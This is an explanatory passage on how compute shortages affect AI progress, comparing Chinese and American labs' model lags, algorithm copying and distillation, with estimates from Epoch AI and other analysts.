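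Epoch AI concludes that labs with little compute probably don't find new methods faster than better-supplied labs, and may well find them more slowly. Scarcity does give labs more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, and a failed idea wastes less compute in a small training run. But better-supplied labs can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google also developed many of the most important innovations, including modern language models and reasoning models.

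Leaders at the Chinese developers Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described a lack of chips as the major constraint on their ambitions, according to David Feith in an article for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. Feith also cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. TheWhiteBox's newsletter *US China War Guide for 2026 Part Two* reports that the head of Alibaba's Qwen models saw at most a 20% chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years.

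Such comments are mostly about chips in general. MiniMax and Z.ai provide more direct evidence, because they use a large share of their research compute for experiments. They do this even though they could copy methods from American labs, so Epoch AI concludes that copying doesn't remove the need to experiment.

Export controls are only one reason for the shortage. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Chinese labs, especially start-ups, also have less capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

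### A lag of months

Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier despite having far fewer chips. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that their best models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Froman (2026) in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that the model suggested China was about six to eight months behind. A joint US–UK government assessment put the lag in cyber capabilities at about six months.

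The latest measurements differ more. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long openly available models take to match proprietary models' earlier scores. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. But in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have US models pulled ahead again?"), 祁 (2026) notes that the same model scores only 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The index had recently switched to harder tests, with more software engineering and more questions that developers can't see in advance. On the previous version, a Kimi model ranked fourth.

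A short lag can mean a large gap in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. If American labs have doubled their pace, a three-month lag now represents as much progress as a six-month lag did before.

The delay formula gives a rough idea of how far behind Chinese labs should be. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If a Chinese lab has a tenth of its American rival's compute, and both labs' compute grows fourfold a year, the Chinese lab's compute is about 20 months behind. The lag in its models depends on whether it can copy its rival's algorithms or has to find its own (φ = 0.7).

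| Software progress per year | Lag if it copies all algorithms at once | Lag if it finds all algorithms itself |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 10 months | 17 months |
| 10-fold | 7 months | 16 months |

The measured average of seven months is about what we would expect if Chinese labs received their rivals' algorithms for free, and less than half of what we would expect if they worked alone. The comparison is rough, since China's largest developers have more compute than MiniMax or Z.ai, and some labs rent or smuggle chips. Models tuned to do well on benchmarks would also appear closer to the frontier than they are.

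### Learning from better-supplied rivals

Labs can learn from one another by reading published research, hiring each other's staff and trying to reproduce a rival's product once they know it is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. Several labs also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less compute.

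Distillation helps developers short of chips more directly. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* reports Anthropic's allegation that four Chinese firms used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these firms, and nobody has independently verified its figures. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

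It is unclear how much of the Chinese labs' success distillation explains. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that labs mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains. On this view, a lab without access to Claude could pay human experts for similar data, though this would be slower and more expensive. *Fortune* reported in September that US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts interviewed for *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress. SCSP acknowledges that benchmarks can't separate gains due to Chinese engineering from gains due to distillation.

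The important question in a worldwide shortage is what happens when the leaders slow down too. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) examine this question for a deliberate American slowdown. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from domestic chips, talent and data, and those that depend on the United States through smuggled chips, distillation or returning researchers.

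The lag alone can't show how large each part is. A lab that stays seven months behind improves exactly as fast as the leader, even if it discovers almost nothing itself. If a chip shock halved the leader's pace, such a lab could catch up for a few months, but then it would run out of things to copy and could progress only as fast as its own research allowed.

American labs can study Chinese open models as easily as Chinese labs can study American research. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers are already building products on Chinese models. In a worldwide shortage every lab, including the American ones, would have fewer new ideas to borrow, so the Chinese lag is not a good estimate of the delay that a global loss of chips would cause.

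Chinese labs may soon have to rely more on their own research even without a shortage. The leading American companies no longer release their most advanced models publicly, and 祁 argues that they are trying to keep their capabilities from spreading. If Chinese labs fall further behind as a result, that would be better evidence of how labs cope with few chips and little outside help. The evidence would still be hard to interpret, because American labs are also using AI to speed up their own research.
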